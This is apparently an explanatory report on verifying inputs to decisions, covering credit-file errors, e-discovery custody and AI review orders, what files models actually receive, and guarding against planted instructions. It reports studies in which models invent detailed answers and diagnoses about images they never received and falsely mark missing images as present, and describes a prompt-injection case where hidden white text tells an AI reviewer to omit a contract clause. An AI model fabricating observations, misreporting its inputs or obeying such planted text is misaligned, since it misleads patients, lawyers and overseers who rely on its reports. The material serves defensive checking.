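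Data that comes directly from its source can still be wrong for the decision. The lender needs to check that the account belongs to the applicant. An applicant with two accounts may share only the one without loan repayments, although regular transfers to an unknown account can reveal this. A tax return shows last year's income, but the applicant may have lost their job since then. A friend who owns a company could pay the applicant a false salary for three months, and the bank would report those payments accurately. Comparing the payments with tax records makes this fraud harder, because the friend would also have to report the salary and pay tax on it.

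### Errors in consumer credit files

Lenders also get data from credit bureaus, companies that collect people's borrowing records and calculate scores from them. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, measured how often these records are wrong. According to Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports*, the agency recruited 1,001 people and helped them review their reports from the three national bureaus and dispute any errors.

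| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Identified at least one error that might affect their score | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed after a dispute | 20% |
| Had a change in their credit score | 13% |
| Had errors that might have led to a refusal or worse terms | 5% |

Many of the errors were therefore harmless, but one person in 20 may have been paying more for credit, or failing to get it, because of a mistake. PERC (2017), a research group, compared these results with its own study's and concluded that the two broadly agreed. The bureaus' trade association had funded PERC's study, but not the FTC's.

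The 20% figure may be too high or too low. US law requires bureaus to delete disputed information they cannot verify, so some of the deleted entries may have been correct. The bureaus may also have refused to correct some real errors. In a later FTC survey of participants whose disputes had not been resolved, most still believed their report was wrong. The main study dates from 2012, and error rates may have changed since.

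These percentages do not measure how often a bureau merges two people's records into one file. Lenders have no shared customer number, so a bureau has to match records by name, address, date of birth and Social Security number. If its rules tolerate misspellings and changes of address, they may combine the records of a father and son who share a name and address. Rules that are too strict split one person's history into two files, and a lender may then see only some of their debts.

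A merged file can be very hard to correct. In 2013 an Oregon jury awarded Julie Miller $18.6 million against the credit bureau Equifax, which had mixed another person's records into her file and failed to fix the error despite about two years of complaints. A judge later reduced the punitive part of the award to $1.62 million.

A merged credit file combines entries from two different people. Each entry may be accurate, so a lender could check every debt with the company that reported it and find nothing wrong. Before a lender's model uses the file, software can compare its dates of birth, Social Security numbers and past addresses with those on the application. If they conflict, the lender should ask the applicant which debts are theirs.

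## Legal discovery: showing that a document set is whole and unaltered

A party to a lawsuit has to get many of its documents from an opponent, who may benefit if some are missing. In US federal courts, each side searches its own files for what the other has requested in discovery, and can withhold privileged material such as legal advice. A document is *responsive* if it falls within a request. A lawyer signs each response to certify that it was made after a reasonable inquiry.

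A large case can involve millions of files, so lawyers use software to pick out those likely to be relevant. Since 2012, US courts have accepted *technology-assisted review* (TAR), which traditionally means software that learns from documents lawyers have labelled. Language models can now do the same job from written instructions, but both kinds of software can search only the documents they are given.

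### From a laptop to the opponent's lawyers

Suppose a customer sues a company over faulty pumps. The company's documents pass through several stages before the customer's lawyers see them, and each stage should leave a record.

| Stage | Record | What it shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | An instruction to keep files, and a list of who received it | The company told these people to stop deleting | The list left out an engineer |
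| Collection | A list of sources, with a hash of each copy | Each copy matched its source at that moment | Someone deleted a folder the day before |
| Transfer | A custody log | Who held each copy, when, and what they did with it | Somebody forgot or invented an entry |
| Processing | Counts of files unpacked, removed and failed | Every file has a known outcome | The software misread a file and reported no error |
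| Loading | A list of the documents in the review software | Everything that left processing arrived | A document arrived without its text |
| Production | Numbered pages and an index | Which pages the opponent received | A relevant document never got a number |

The list of sources is the nearest thing to a description of what the document set should contain. The Northern District of California's *2nd Stipulated Order re Discovery of ESI* (2025), on electronically stored information (ESI), lists email, files and databases that the parties believe hold relevant material. It also bars parties from withholding a responsive document they know about on the grounds that their search missed it.

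Dragging a file to another disk can change its creation date without changing its hash, because the computer stores that date outside the file. If the dates may be in dispute, the examiner can copy the whole disk, dates included, and hash that copy.

The first entry in the custody log might record that an examiner copied an engineer's laptop on 3 March, with the hash of the copy and the number on the sealed bag. The clerk who receives the drive on 4 March recomputes the hash and adds an entry. If the values match, nobody altered the copy on the way, even if the courier forgot to sign. The log and the hash cannot show what the engineer did to the laptop before the examiner copied it, although an examiner may find traces of deleted files on the disk.

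Processing software then opens email archives and compressed folders, and separates attachments from messages. It discards standard program files by comparing their hashes with a list that NIST publishes. The company should be able to account for every item:

| Step | Items |
|---|---|
| Files after unpacking | 2,400,000 |
| Standard program files removed | −400,000 |
| Duplicates removed | −950,000 |
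| Files the software could not read | −50,000 |
| Documents that should be in the review software | 1,000,000 |

If the review software holds only 999,000 documents, 1,000 have gone missing on the way, and comparing the two lists will identify them.

Finally, the company stamps each page with a consecutive *Bates number*. A gap in the numbers reveals a missing page only if the page was lost after numbering. Parties often produce page images instead of the original files. The index can list each original file's hash, but the recipient can't check the hash without that file.

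### Removing duplicates

An email sent to 30 colleagues may appear 31 times in a collection, counting the sender's copy. Software finds duplicates of ordinary files by comparing hashes of the whole file. Each recipient's copy of an email contains different delivery information, so its whole-file hash differs too. For emails, the software instead hashes selected parts, typically the sender, recipients, date, subject, body and attachments.

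The choice of which parts of an email to hash can hide evidence. The sender's copy shows who was blind-copied, but the other recipients' copies don't. If the software leaves that field out of the hash, it treats all the copies as duplicates and may keep one that lacks the blind-copied recipient's name. It may also discard the record of who had the email, which matters if an executive denies receiving it. Good practice is to keep a list of every mailbox in which each email appeared. Two suppliers may hash different parts, so their email hashes are not necessarily comparable.

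### The exception report

An *exception report* lists the files that processing software could not read and the reason for each, commonly a password, a damaged file or an unsupported format. Staff can ask the owner for the password, collect the file again or open it in the program that created it. Files that remain unreadable should stay on the list with a note of what staff tried.

Some failures don't appear in the report. A scanned contract saved as a PDF may contain only a picture of each page, so the software opens it without an error, extracts no text and records a success. A reviewer who opened the file could read the contract, but a keyword search or a model that receives only extracted text would find nothing. To catch these files, staff can list every document that has several pages but almost no text.

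Optical character recognition (OCR) can turn the pictures into text, but it makes mistakes. If it reads "defect" as "detect", a search for "defect" will miss the page. A language model may work out the right word from the context, unless the page is so faint that OCR captures too little of the text.

The extracted text can also contain more than the page image shows. Court orders commonly require it to include comments, tracked changes and hidden content. A model may therefore receive words that a person looking at the image never sees, possibly including instructions aimed at the model.

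### Linked files and chat messages

People increasingly send a link to a shared file instead of attaching a copy. Suppose a manager emails a link to a budget on 4 May, when it allows $2 million for pump repairs. A colleague changes the figure to $3 million on 20 May, and the company collects the file in September. A matching hash will show that the file hasn't changed since September, but anyone who reads the email beside that file will think the recipient saw $3 million. The 4 May version is available only if the storage service kept a history of changes.

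Courts have had trouble fitting links into rules written for attachments. In litigation against Uber, the Northern District of California's *Order on ESI Protocol Disputes* (2024) defined a document's family by its attachments and postponed deciding how to treat files stored in the cloud. The parties in a newer case, *James v. Cerebras*, agreed on a procedure in July 2026. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), a party can ask for up to 100 linked documents. Within 14 days, the other side must produce the version that existed at collection or explain why not, and it should produce the version from the day of sending if it can. This is a sensible compromise for a few important files, but it leaves most linked files unchecked, and the requesting party must first notice that a link matters.

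Chat messages are hard to divide into documents. A reply such as "Yes, do it" means little without the question, which may have come three hours earlier. The Cerebras parties agreed that each document must cover at least 24 hours of conversation and keep emojis and images. Software that cuts at midnight can still separate a question asked at 11:50 p.m. from an answer at 12:10 a.m., so a reviewer, human or machine, should be able to see the neighbouring day's messages.

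### Proving authenticity in court

A party that wants to use a document at trial must first authenticate it. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. Under Rule 901(b), for example, a witness who knows the item can identify it, or the party can describe a "process or system" and show that it produces an accurate result (Rule 901(b)(9)).

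Since December 2017, Rule 902 has allowed a written certificate from a qualified person to replace a live witness for two kinds of electronic evidence. Rule 902(13) covers records that a system generates, such as a phone's location log, and the certificate must show that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. For these copies, the qualified person usually certifies that they computed the hashes of the original and the copy and that the two matched. The other side must get notice and a chance to inspect the certificate and the evidence.

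The examiner could use the hash in her custody log to certify under Rule 902(14) that the copy matches the engineer's laptop. The customer's lawyers could still argue that somebody else wrote an email on it, and the certificate would not show whether the company collected every laptop.

Courts seldom discuss Rule 901(b)(9) in writing. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the Texas Law Review, found only 19 federal opinions on authentication under the rule between January 2020 and 1 April 2026. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in two of them. Thirteen opinions mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge as another method, and five mentioned certificates under Rule 902. The evidence was admissible or potentially admissible in 12 cases. The count excludes cases in which nobody objected or the judge ruled without a written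 opinion, so it doesn't show how often lawyers use the rule.

The opinions are more useful as a guide to what a certificate should contain. A Mississippi court refused to treat movement data from a UPS truck as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. A New York court would not admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages as a group because the government's certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. The essay argues that such rulings confuse whether an item is what the party claims with whether its content is reliable. That is a fair criticism of the rule's wording, but until the wording changes, someone who certifies a system's records should explain how the system works and why its results are accurate.

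AI was allegedly used in only one of the 19 cases, to decrypt and organise those messages. A separate rule for AI-generated evidence, proposed Rule 707, is still a draft. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has also drafted, but not approved, a Rule 901(c) for deepfakes. A party claiming that an item is fake would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual.

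### What sampling can and cannot find

An authentic document can still be left out of the review. Suppose the pump company's software retrieves 100,000 of the 1,000,000 loaded documents, and lawyers find that 32,400 are relevant. To estimate what the software missed, they read a random sample of 1,500 from the other 900,000 and find six relevant documents. That is an *elusion rate* of 0.4%, which implies 3,600 missed documents. *Recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the review found, is then 32,400 out of 36,000, or 90%.

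The estimate is rough because it depends on six documents. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,300 to 7,800 missed documents, which puts recall between 81% and 96%. A larger sample would narrow that range.

Sampling the 900,000 loaded documents cannot find relevant documents among the 50,000 files that were never loaded. If those files are relevant at the same 3.6% rate as the loaded documents, they contain another 1,800 relevant documents.

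| | Loaded documents only | With the unreadable files |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found | 32,400 | 32,400 |
| Missed by the software | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Never loaded | Not counted | 1,800 |
| All relevant documents | 36,000 | 37,800 |
| Recall | 90% | 86% |

Even if the lawyers read all 900,000 rejected documents, their figure would still leave out those 1,800. The true number could easily be higher, because people tend to put passwords on files that matter. If 10% of the unreadable files are relevant, recall falls to 79%. The company can test this by opening a random sample of files from the exception report by hand, even if that is slow. Any that cannot be opened should count as unknown, not as irrelevant.

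Search terms can also exclude relevant documents without anyone noticing. If the company loads only documents that contain certain words, and those words catch 80% of the relevant ones, software that finds 90% of the relevant documents it receives will find 72% of all relevant documents. Lawyers who sample only the software's rejects would still estimate 90%. They also need to sample the documents that contain none of the words.

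The recipient can run its own test, because both sides have copies of many emails. The customer's lawyers could list 200 relevant emails that their client exchanged with the pump company and check how many the company produced. These emails aren't a random sample of the company's files, and the test doesn't cover internal messages. But if 40 are missing, something went wrong in collection, processing or review.

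### Court orders on review by generative AI

A missing-email test of this kind may be a recipient's only way to get more information. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case, LinkedIn applied 25 search strings to the files of 19 people, then used Relativity aiR, a tool built on a language model, to decide which of the resulting 204,444 documents were responsive. The tool works from extracted text, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*.

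LinkedIn disclosed the search strings and the name of the tool. When the plaintiffs asked for more, the company added that the tool had no training set and made the final decisions, and that people checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs wanted elusion estimates, error rates and the number of human reviewers. They also wanted LinkedIn to drop the search strings and run the tool on everything.

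The judge refused in an order signed on 30 June 2026. She treated the tool as a form of TAR, so LinkedIn had met its duty under the parties' existing agreement by disclosing that it would use the tool. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, note that the plaintiffs had never argued that the search strings were too narrow. To get the figures, the plaintiffs would have needed to show a "specific deficiency" in what LinkedIn produced.

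Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) calls this the right result, because a language model is one more tool in a familiar process. That is reasonable for the choice of tool. But ComplexDiscovery points out that only the producing party has the data to calculate elusion. The recipient must therefore find a fault before it can see the figures that might reveal one. An elusion estimate for the tool would probably have covered only the 204,444 documents anyway, not those the search strings excluded.

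Six or seven days later, another judge in the same district approved the much more demanding Cerebras agreement. Authors are suing the company over language models allegedly trained on pirated books. A party that uses AI to decide what to produce must disclose:

- which model and version it used, and where the model ran
- how it chose the documents for the AI, including any search terms, date limits and removal of duplicates
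- which types of document it kept from the AI, such as images, spreadsheets or badly scanned pages, and how it reviewed them instead
- every prompt, with any later change marked up within three business days.

The third item comes closest to an exception report. A recipient should also ask how many documents of each type there were, since "some spreadsheets" could mean 50 or 50,000.

The agreement also covers using two filters in a row, the discovery lawyer Twigger explains in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*. A party must disclose the plan in advance, compare the results with and without the extra filter, and let the other side sample what it excluded. These steps help catch relevant documents that search terms miss. Twigger would not have agreed to the terms herself, because nothing in the federal rules requires a party to disclose its prompts or error rates.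 She suspects that the lawyers wanted to avoid fighting over each question separately.

The agreement's test for missed documents uses a fixed elusion limit, which is lenient when relevant documents are rare. The parties must sample enough of the rejected documents for a margin of error of plus or minus 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, which by the usual formula means about 2,400 documents. If more than 3% are relevant, the parties must discuss corrective measures. Twigger calls the 3% limit "pretty aggressive", but in the pump case 3% of the 900,000 rejected documents would be 27,000, and recall would be only 55%. The parties must also report recall, which is the better measure.

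Other courts and parties have taken positions in between. In a US government discrimination case against Tesla, the protocol calls for a "statistically sound methodology to determine the recall rate" and enough disclosure for an informed negotiation, as quoted in TransPerfect Legal's *EEOC v. Tesla, Inc*. In *FTC v. Uber*, on 2 July 2026, a court ordered a party using older TAR software to hand over a sample of non-responsive documents from its training set. The review-software company DISCO says the outcome differed from Schulte because there was a specific challenge to the software's results and no agreement on transparency. In Britain, the Competition Appeal Tribunal declined in December 2025 to require or forbid AI-assisted review in *Gormsen v. Meta*.

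An expert witness who uses AI to choose documents may have to disclose more than a party's lawyers do. The Conservation Law Foundation is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in Connecticut. Its expert, the historian Naomi Oreskes, worked with an assistant who used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter Shell's documents. In November 2026 a district judge held that the prompts her team used to select documents are part of the basis for her opinions, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). The foundation has until 18 December to hand over the prompts, but nobody kept a complete record of them, so Shell can't repeat the search and may never learn which documents the expert didn't see.

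## Confirming what a general-purpose model actually received

A lawyer who uploads a contract to a general-purpose model knows which file she chose, but not how much of it reached the model. Software usually changes a file before the model receives it. Much of this *preprocessing* runs on the servers of the *provider* (the company that supplies the model), so the *deployer* (the organisation that uses the model) cannot observe it.

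### From upload to model

Claude accepts images only as JPEG, PNG, GIF or WebP files, according to Anthropic's *Vision*, so a hospital has to convert a DICOM scan before sending it. If software sends the wrong format, it should get an error, which somebody will notice. An animated GIF is more dangerous because Claude receives only the first frame, so a user who exported a CT scan as an animation would get an answer about one slice.

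Word documents and slide decks reach the model without their pictures. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, when a program sends a PDF through the company's API, the interface other software uses to reach a model, the model gets both the text and an image of each page. From a Word file it gets only the text, so a report whose main evidence is a chart arrives without the chart. Google's *Document understanding* says that Gemini also treats files other than PDFs as plain text. Converting the document to PDF first avoids the problem.

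OpenAI's API reads up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet in a spreadsheet and adds a summary written by a model. If a bank sent 5,000 loans on one sheet, the model would receive at most 1,000 of them.

PDFs also have limits, which can differ between two products from the same company. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, Claude's API turns each page into an image and adds the extracted text. It accepts up to 600 pages per request, or 100 for models with a smaller *context window* (the most material a model can take in at once). In the Claude app, according to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, the model can use the visual content of PDFs under 100 pages but gets only the text of those over 1,000. The rule for a 500-page PDF is unclear. Whether the model receives page images matters for scanned documents, which may contain no text to extract.

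Providers shrink large images, usually without returning an error. Claude's newer models accept up to 2,576 pixels on the longest side and 4,784 patches of 28 × 28 pixels. By the formula in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, an X-ray of 2,500 × 3,000 pixels would shrink to 1,750 × 2,100 and lose about half its pixels. Older Claude models have lower limits and shrink an A4 page scanned at 1,075 × 1,520 pixels to 924 × 1,307 because it needs too many patches, even though neither side is over the limit.

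The default can also change with the model. OpenAI keeps nearly all images at their original size for GPT-6 Astra and rejects those that need more than 30,000 patches. For GPT-5.4, it shrinks any image over 2,500 patches by default. Switching between these models can therefore change the resolution of the images they receive, even if the deployer sends the same files.

Lowering image resolution can make a model much less accurate. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many providers' models, ran 1,730 questions at low and automatic resolution for *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*. GPT-5.5 answered 65.2% correctly at low resolution and 79.0% at automatic. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only about two points lower at low resolution than at automatic.

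Long documents may reach the model in pieces. Providers measure text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, the software gives the model up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text directly. If a single document is longer, the model gets the first 110,000 tokens, and a search tool fetches passages from the rest when they seem relevant to the question. ChatGPT accepts text files of up to 2 million tokens, according to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*. With a file that long, the model could get about 95% of the text only through search.

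Multiple documents share the 110,000 tokens. The software divides half of the allowance equally and the other half in proportion to how much of each document remains after the equal share. Ten documents of 30,000 tokens each would get 11,000 tokens apiece, or about 37% of their text. OpenAI warns that these details may change, and its guide still covers models it is retiring, so a deployer should test the current behaviour.

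Material can also drop out of a long conversation. By default, OpenAI's API returns an error if the input is too long for the model. If a developer chooses the "auto" setting, the API instead drops items from the beginning of the conversation, according to OpenAI, and these often include the document under discussion. One developer complained in *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior* that this setting was cutting anything over about 75,000 tokens, far below the limits of the models the developer had tried. OpenAI describes another option, *compaction*, which keeps the user's messages and replaces the rest of the history with a single condensed item. A file that the software itself fetched earlier may survive only in condensed form.

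### What a CT scan loses as an ordinary image

A CT scan exported as PNG or JPEG files still looks like a CT scan, but it has lost most of the information that gives it medical meaning.

| Property | In the DICOM series | In an exported picture |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Values that convert to tissue density | Usually 256 shades of grey with no units |
| Scale | Millimetres per pixel | Pixels only |
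| Orientation | Directions relative to the body | Nothing to reveal a mirrored image |
| Neighbouring slices | Position of every slice | One slice, or files in an order someone chose |
| Scan settings | Series, contrast and reconstruction kernel | Missing unless printed on the picture |
| Identity | Patient and study identifiers | Missing unless printed on the picture |

The loss of brightness values is the least obvious. CT densities run from −1,000 Hounsfield units for air to about 3,000 for dense bone, according to Innolitics' *Medical Imaging AI/ML Engineering Guide* (2025). If export software spreads those 4,000 units over 256 shades, each shade covers about 16 units, so fluid at 10 units and soft tissue at 40 would be only about two shades apart.

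Export software therefore usually keeps a narrower range, called a *window*. With a window from −160 to 240 units, each shade covers about 1.6 units, which is fine enough to distinguish fluid from soft tissue. But everything below −160 turns black, including most of the lung. A faint lung nodule at −600 units would disappear, and brightening the picture could not recover it.

Conversion can also go wrong. Some DICOM files store low values as white, so software that ignores the relevant field inverts the image. If software misreads signed numbers as unsigned, air at −1,000 becomes 64,536 and appears brighter than any bone.

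A nodule 12 pixels wide in a scan measures 8.4 mm if each pixel covers 0.7 mm, but 6 mm if each covers 0.5 mm, and the difference may determine whether the patient needs another scan. If the provider shrinks the image, the nodule's width in pixels also changes.

A single CT slice can also be misleading, because a blood vessel running through it looks like a small round nodule. A radiologist tells the two apart by following the spot through the neighbouring slices. Sending all the slices may not be possible, since the Claude app accepts 20 images per message, far fewer than a chest CT contains.

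Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic passes image metadata to the model, so adding the missing details to the picture file's metadata doesn't help. A deployer can type the patient's details, pixel size and slice position into the prompt instead, but that text is a separate input, and software can attach it to the wrong picture. It is safer for one program to read the DICOM header, export the picture and write the text in a single step, using a fixed window and keeping the original's unique identifier.

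Both companies advise against using their models to interpret CT scans. A hospital that needs a density or a measurement should use software that reads the DICOM files directly.

### Answers about images that never arrived

Sometimes an image never reaches the model. In the Stanford University study *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when this happens. They wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds, licence plates and satellite views, and sent them without the images to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several variants. A typical question was what type of fracture was visible in an X-ray. GPT-5 then judged the responses, counting a response as a *mirage* if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed any doubt.

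The models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average, and the invented answers were detailed. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The researchers then told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common kind of instruction in AI evaluations. With this instruction, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. A prompt meant to keep a model close to the evidence can therefore make a missing file harder to notice.

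Chat apps produced mirages less often than the APIs until the researchers added the line "Number of attachments: 1". The apps then produced them about as often as the APIs. Some deployers' software writes lines like this automatically. It should count the attachments in the finished request, not the files it was supposed to attach.

Gemini 3 Pro named a disease more often than it answered "normal" when asked to diagnose medical images it had not received. The team asked it 200 times about each of five kinds of image, including a chest X-ray, a brain MRI and a photograph of a mole. "Normal" was still among the most common single answers. The diseases it named included heart attacks and melanoma, which need urgent treatment. The test covered only one model, and GPT-5 made the opposite mistake. It reported no acute abnormality on a chest X-ray it had never received, which could falsely reassure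 a patient whose scan had failed to upload.

In a separate experiment, four models answered six standard sets of test questions with and without the images. On average, they kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. For example, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% of a set of microscopy questions correctly with the images and about 44% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Guessing at random among five options would give 20%.

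That result mostly shows that many test questions can be answered without the images. One of the six sets consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that is right 70% of the time with the images would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions. On unseen questions from the same collection, it beat the leading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The researchers do not claim that models never use images.

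The researchers also proposed removing every question that any of the compared models could answer without the image. This left about a quarter of the questions in three sets, and GPT-5.1's score on microscopy fell to 15.4%. Part of that drop comes from the method itself, which keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image, so a score below chance is not surprising. They warn against treating such scores as absolute.

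### Why a later study found 18%

*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study, found a much lower rate four months later. Vohra asked three newer models to diagnose a missing chest X-ray, brain MRI or photograph of a mole. The models invented a diagnosis in 18% of about 11,700 responses and declined in the rest, according to Sapio (2026), in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*.

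| | Asadi and colleagues | Vohra |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and variants | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Prompts | 200 questions in 20 categories | Three kinds of medical image, each with 12 patient descriptions and none |
| Claimed an attachment | No, in the main test | Yes |
| Answer format | Free text | A form on which the model could leave the diagnosis empty |
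| Counted as a failure | An answer with no doubt and no mention of a missing image | Any named diagnosis, even with a caveat |
| Result | Over 60% on average | 18% overall |

The form is probably one reason for the lower rate. Its yes-or-no field for whether an image was present raised the possibility that there was none and gave the model an easy way to decline. The models were also newer. Vohra's prompt claimed an attachment and he counted answers with caveats, both of which should have raised his figure. Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

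The rate also varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 named a disease in roughly half of its responses, Claude in about 4% and Gemini in under 1%. A deployer therefore needs the rate for its own model and prompt rather than the overall figure.

Small changes in wording also mattered. Claude always declined when the prompt about the mole gave no patient details, but when the prompt began "I am a 65-year-old white man", it named melanoma in 94 of 100 responses. Vohra then replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", and Claude declined all 100 times. A deployer that had tested only the "skin lesion" wording would have missed the problem. GPT-5.4 behaved almost the same with either wording.

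Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Other work suggests that a wrong image is a harder problem than a missing one. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained open models to refuse when an image could not support an answer. The remaining errors mostly involved right and wrong images that looked alike. In Jiang (2026), a radiologist scored 14.1 points higher than the best model on a set of 2,556 questions with missing, damaged or misleading evidence.

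### Four checks, in order

The easiest protection is ordinary software that blocks the call to the model when a required file is missing. It should inspect the finished request, because a file can be in the right folder and still not be attached. Vohra mentions failed retrievals, patient records linked without the scan, and AI agents that pass on only a description of the patient. The software should also open each file and reject any that is empty, damaged or blank. These checks matter most in large batches. Asadi told Live Science that if a few images in a batch are corrupt or missing, the model's output may not show it.

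Once the files are attached, software can compare them with the manifest, which should list each file's hash, page count and image dimensions. The deployer can work out from the provider's rules whether the provider will shrink an image. Claude's API also has a setting, "oversized_image": "error", that makes it reject an image instead of shrinking it, but this doesn't work for PDF pages.

The number of input tokens helps check whether anything arrived. The provider's software counts the tokens and Claude's API reports the count with every response, so the figure doesn't depend on the model's own account. The count must include any tokens reused from an earlier request, which the API lists separately. An image of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels adds 1,296 tokens, so if a short question with that image attached has a count of 110, the image did not reach the model. The count cannot distinguish the right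 scan from another patient's scan of the same size.

When a system searches long documents, the deployer also needs to know which passages the model received. OpenAI's API can return the input items for a given response, and OpenAI's *Input Items* lists file-search results among the details a developer can request.

The next check is *read-back*, in which the deployer asks the model for a detail that is in the file but nowhere else in the request, and software compares the answer with the known value. The detail should be hard to guess, such as a serial number on the last page rather than whether the image is a chest X-ray. For a test file, someone can print a random eight-digit code on several pages, in type as small as the smallest text that matters. A model that never received the code has about one chance in 100 million of guessing it.

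Asking the model to repeat a detail from the document, such as a code (read-back), confirms only that this detail arrived. Read-back is also misleading when the system uses search, because asking for the code makes the search tool fetch the page that contains it, and the real question may fetch different pages.

The last check is to remove the file, keep the prompt exactly the same, and see whether the answers change. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories, so a test with such a warning would underestimate how well the model can answer without the image.

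Answers also vary by chance, so the deployer needs a baseline. Suppose it runs 200 past cases twice with the file and once without. If 4% of the answers differ between the two runs with the file and 35% differ when the file is removed, the file clearly affects the answers. If only 5% differ without the file, the model may be answering from the question alone.

An unchanged answer in a single case means little, because the model may have guessed correctly. A better test is to ask the same question about pairs of files with different right answers, such as two contracts with different end dates. A model that ignores the files will give the same date for both contracts, apart from random variation, and will be wrong about at least one.

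Removal tests multiply the cost of running a model, so most deployers will run them before launch, after every change of model or prompt, and then on a sample of live cases. For serious decisions, software can run them every time. Asadi and colleagues report that in a companion study, a system of heart-imaging models that checked its answers this way reduced its mirage rate to zero without losing accuracy.

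### Why asking the model is weak evidence

Asking the model "Did you receive the file?" is not a reliable substitute for these checks. Vohra's form had a field that asked almost exactly that. In the 100 responses about the 65-year-old man's mole, Claude marked the image as present every time, although there was none. No response in the whole study gave a diagnosis while marking the image as missing, so a program that relied on the field would have let every invented diagnosis through.

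In 62 of its 94 invented diagnoses for that patient, Claude acknowledged in the written explanation that there was no image but still named a disease in the form's diagnosis field. Hospital software that copied only the diagnosis into a patient's record would omit the warning. A reviewer who read only the explanations would count these responses as refusals.

Detailed explanations are not good evidence that a model received an image either. Asadi and colleagues found that models' descriptions of missing images looked no different from their descriptions of real ones. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) found that cues in the text changed medical models' explanations more than cues in the image did.

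When a model is asked whether it received a file, a "no" is more useful than a "yes". If the model's output indicates that a file is missing or unreadable, the software should stop and someone should investigate, even if the output is sometimes wrong.

### A contract that is too long

Suppose a lawyer uploads a 400-page contract to ChatGPT Enterprise and asks for the limit on the supplier's liability. OpenAI estimates that 128,000 tokens is roughly 200 pages, so the contract has about 256,000 tokens. The model receives only the first 110,000 tokens, up to about page 172.

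Clause 14.2, on page 40, limits liability to £2 million. An amendment on page 310 reads: "In clause 14.2, replace £2 million with £5 million." The amendment does not contain the word "liability", so a search for the liability limit may not find it. If the search misses it, the model answers £2 million and quotes page 40, and the lawyer who checks the quotation finds it correct.

| Check | Result |
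|---|---|
| Is the file attached? | Yes |
| Does its hash match the manifest? | Yes |
| Does its text fit within 110,000 tokens? | No, it is more than twice as long |
| Can the model repeat a code from page 400? | Possibly, because the search tool can find the code |
| Does the answer change without pages 173 to 400? | No, it is still £2 million |

Only comparing the lengths gives a clear warning, and the lawyer can do this before asking any questions. The removal test is weaker evidence because it only suggests that the later pages had no effect on the answer, which would also be true if they contained nothing relevant.

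She can split the contract into three parts of about 85,000 tokens and upload each to a separate chat, so that they don't share one allowance. She can then ask in each chat for every passage that limits liability or mentions clause 14.2. The third part includes page 310, so the model now receives the amendment. It could still overlook the amendment, but that would be a reasoning error.

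## Keeping instructions inside documents from steering the model

A contract can contain text that one party wrote for the model. For example, a supplier could add a sentence in white text on a white page that tells any AI reviewer to leave a certain clause out of its summary. The file would still be genuine, complete and current, its hash would match, and the model would receive every word. It would pass all seven tests, but the model might follow the hidden instruction and omit the clause.

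A document can contain instructions that steer the model, a problem called *prompt injection*. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review for health systems, describes it as input that a model interprets as instructions instead of data. Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) explain in *A2AS* that it works because a model processes the deployer's instructions and outside material in one context window, with no clear boundary between them. An ordinary database has such a boundary, so it stores whatever someone types into the "surname" field as a surname.

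A model told to ignore every instruction in a document could miss real changes to a contract. The amendment on page 310 was an instruction to replace £2 million with £5 million, and the lawyer needed the model to apply it. The model has to distinguish text that changes the contract from text meant to change how the model reviews it, and both may be written in the same legal language.

### Who writes the evidence

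In all four fields, people outside the organisation write much of what a model reads, and some of them would gain from a particular answer.

| Field | Text that outsiders write | Decision it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Referral letters, notes copied from other hospitals, free text in DICOM headers | Diagnosis or treatment |
| Aviation maintenance | Suppliers' specifications and offers, remarks on certificates, other firms' repair notes | Which part to buy or fit |
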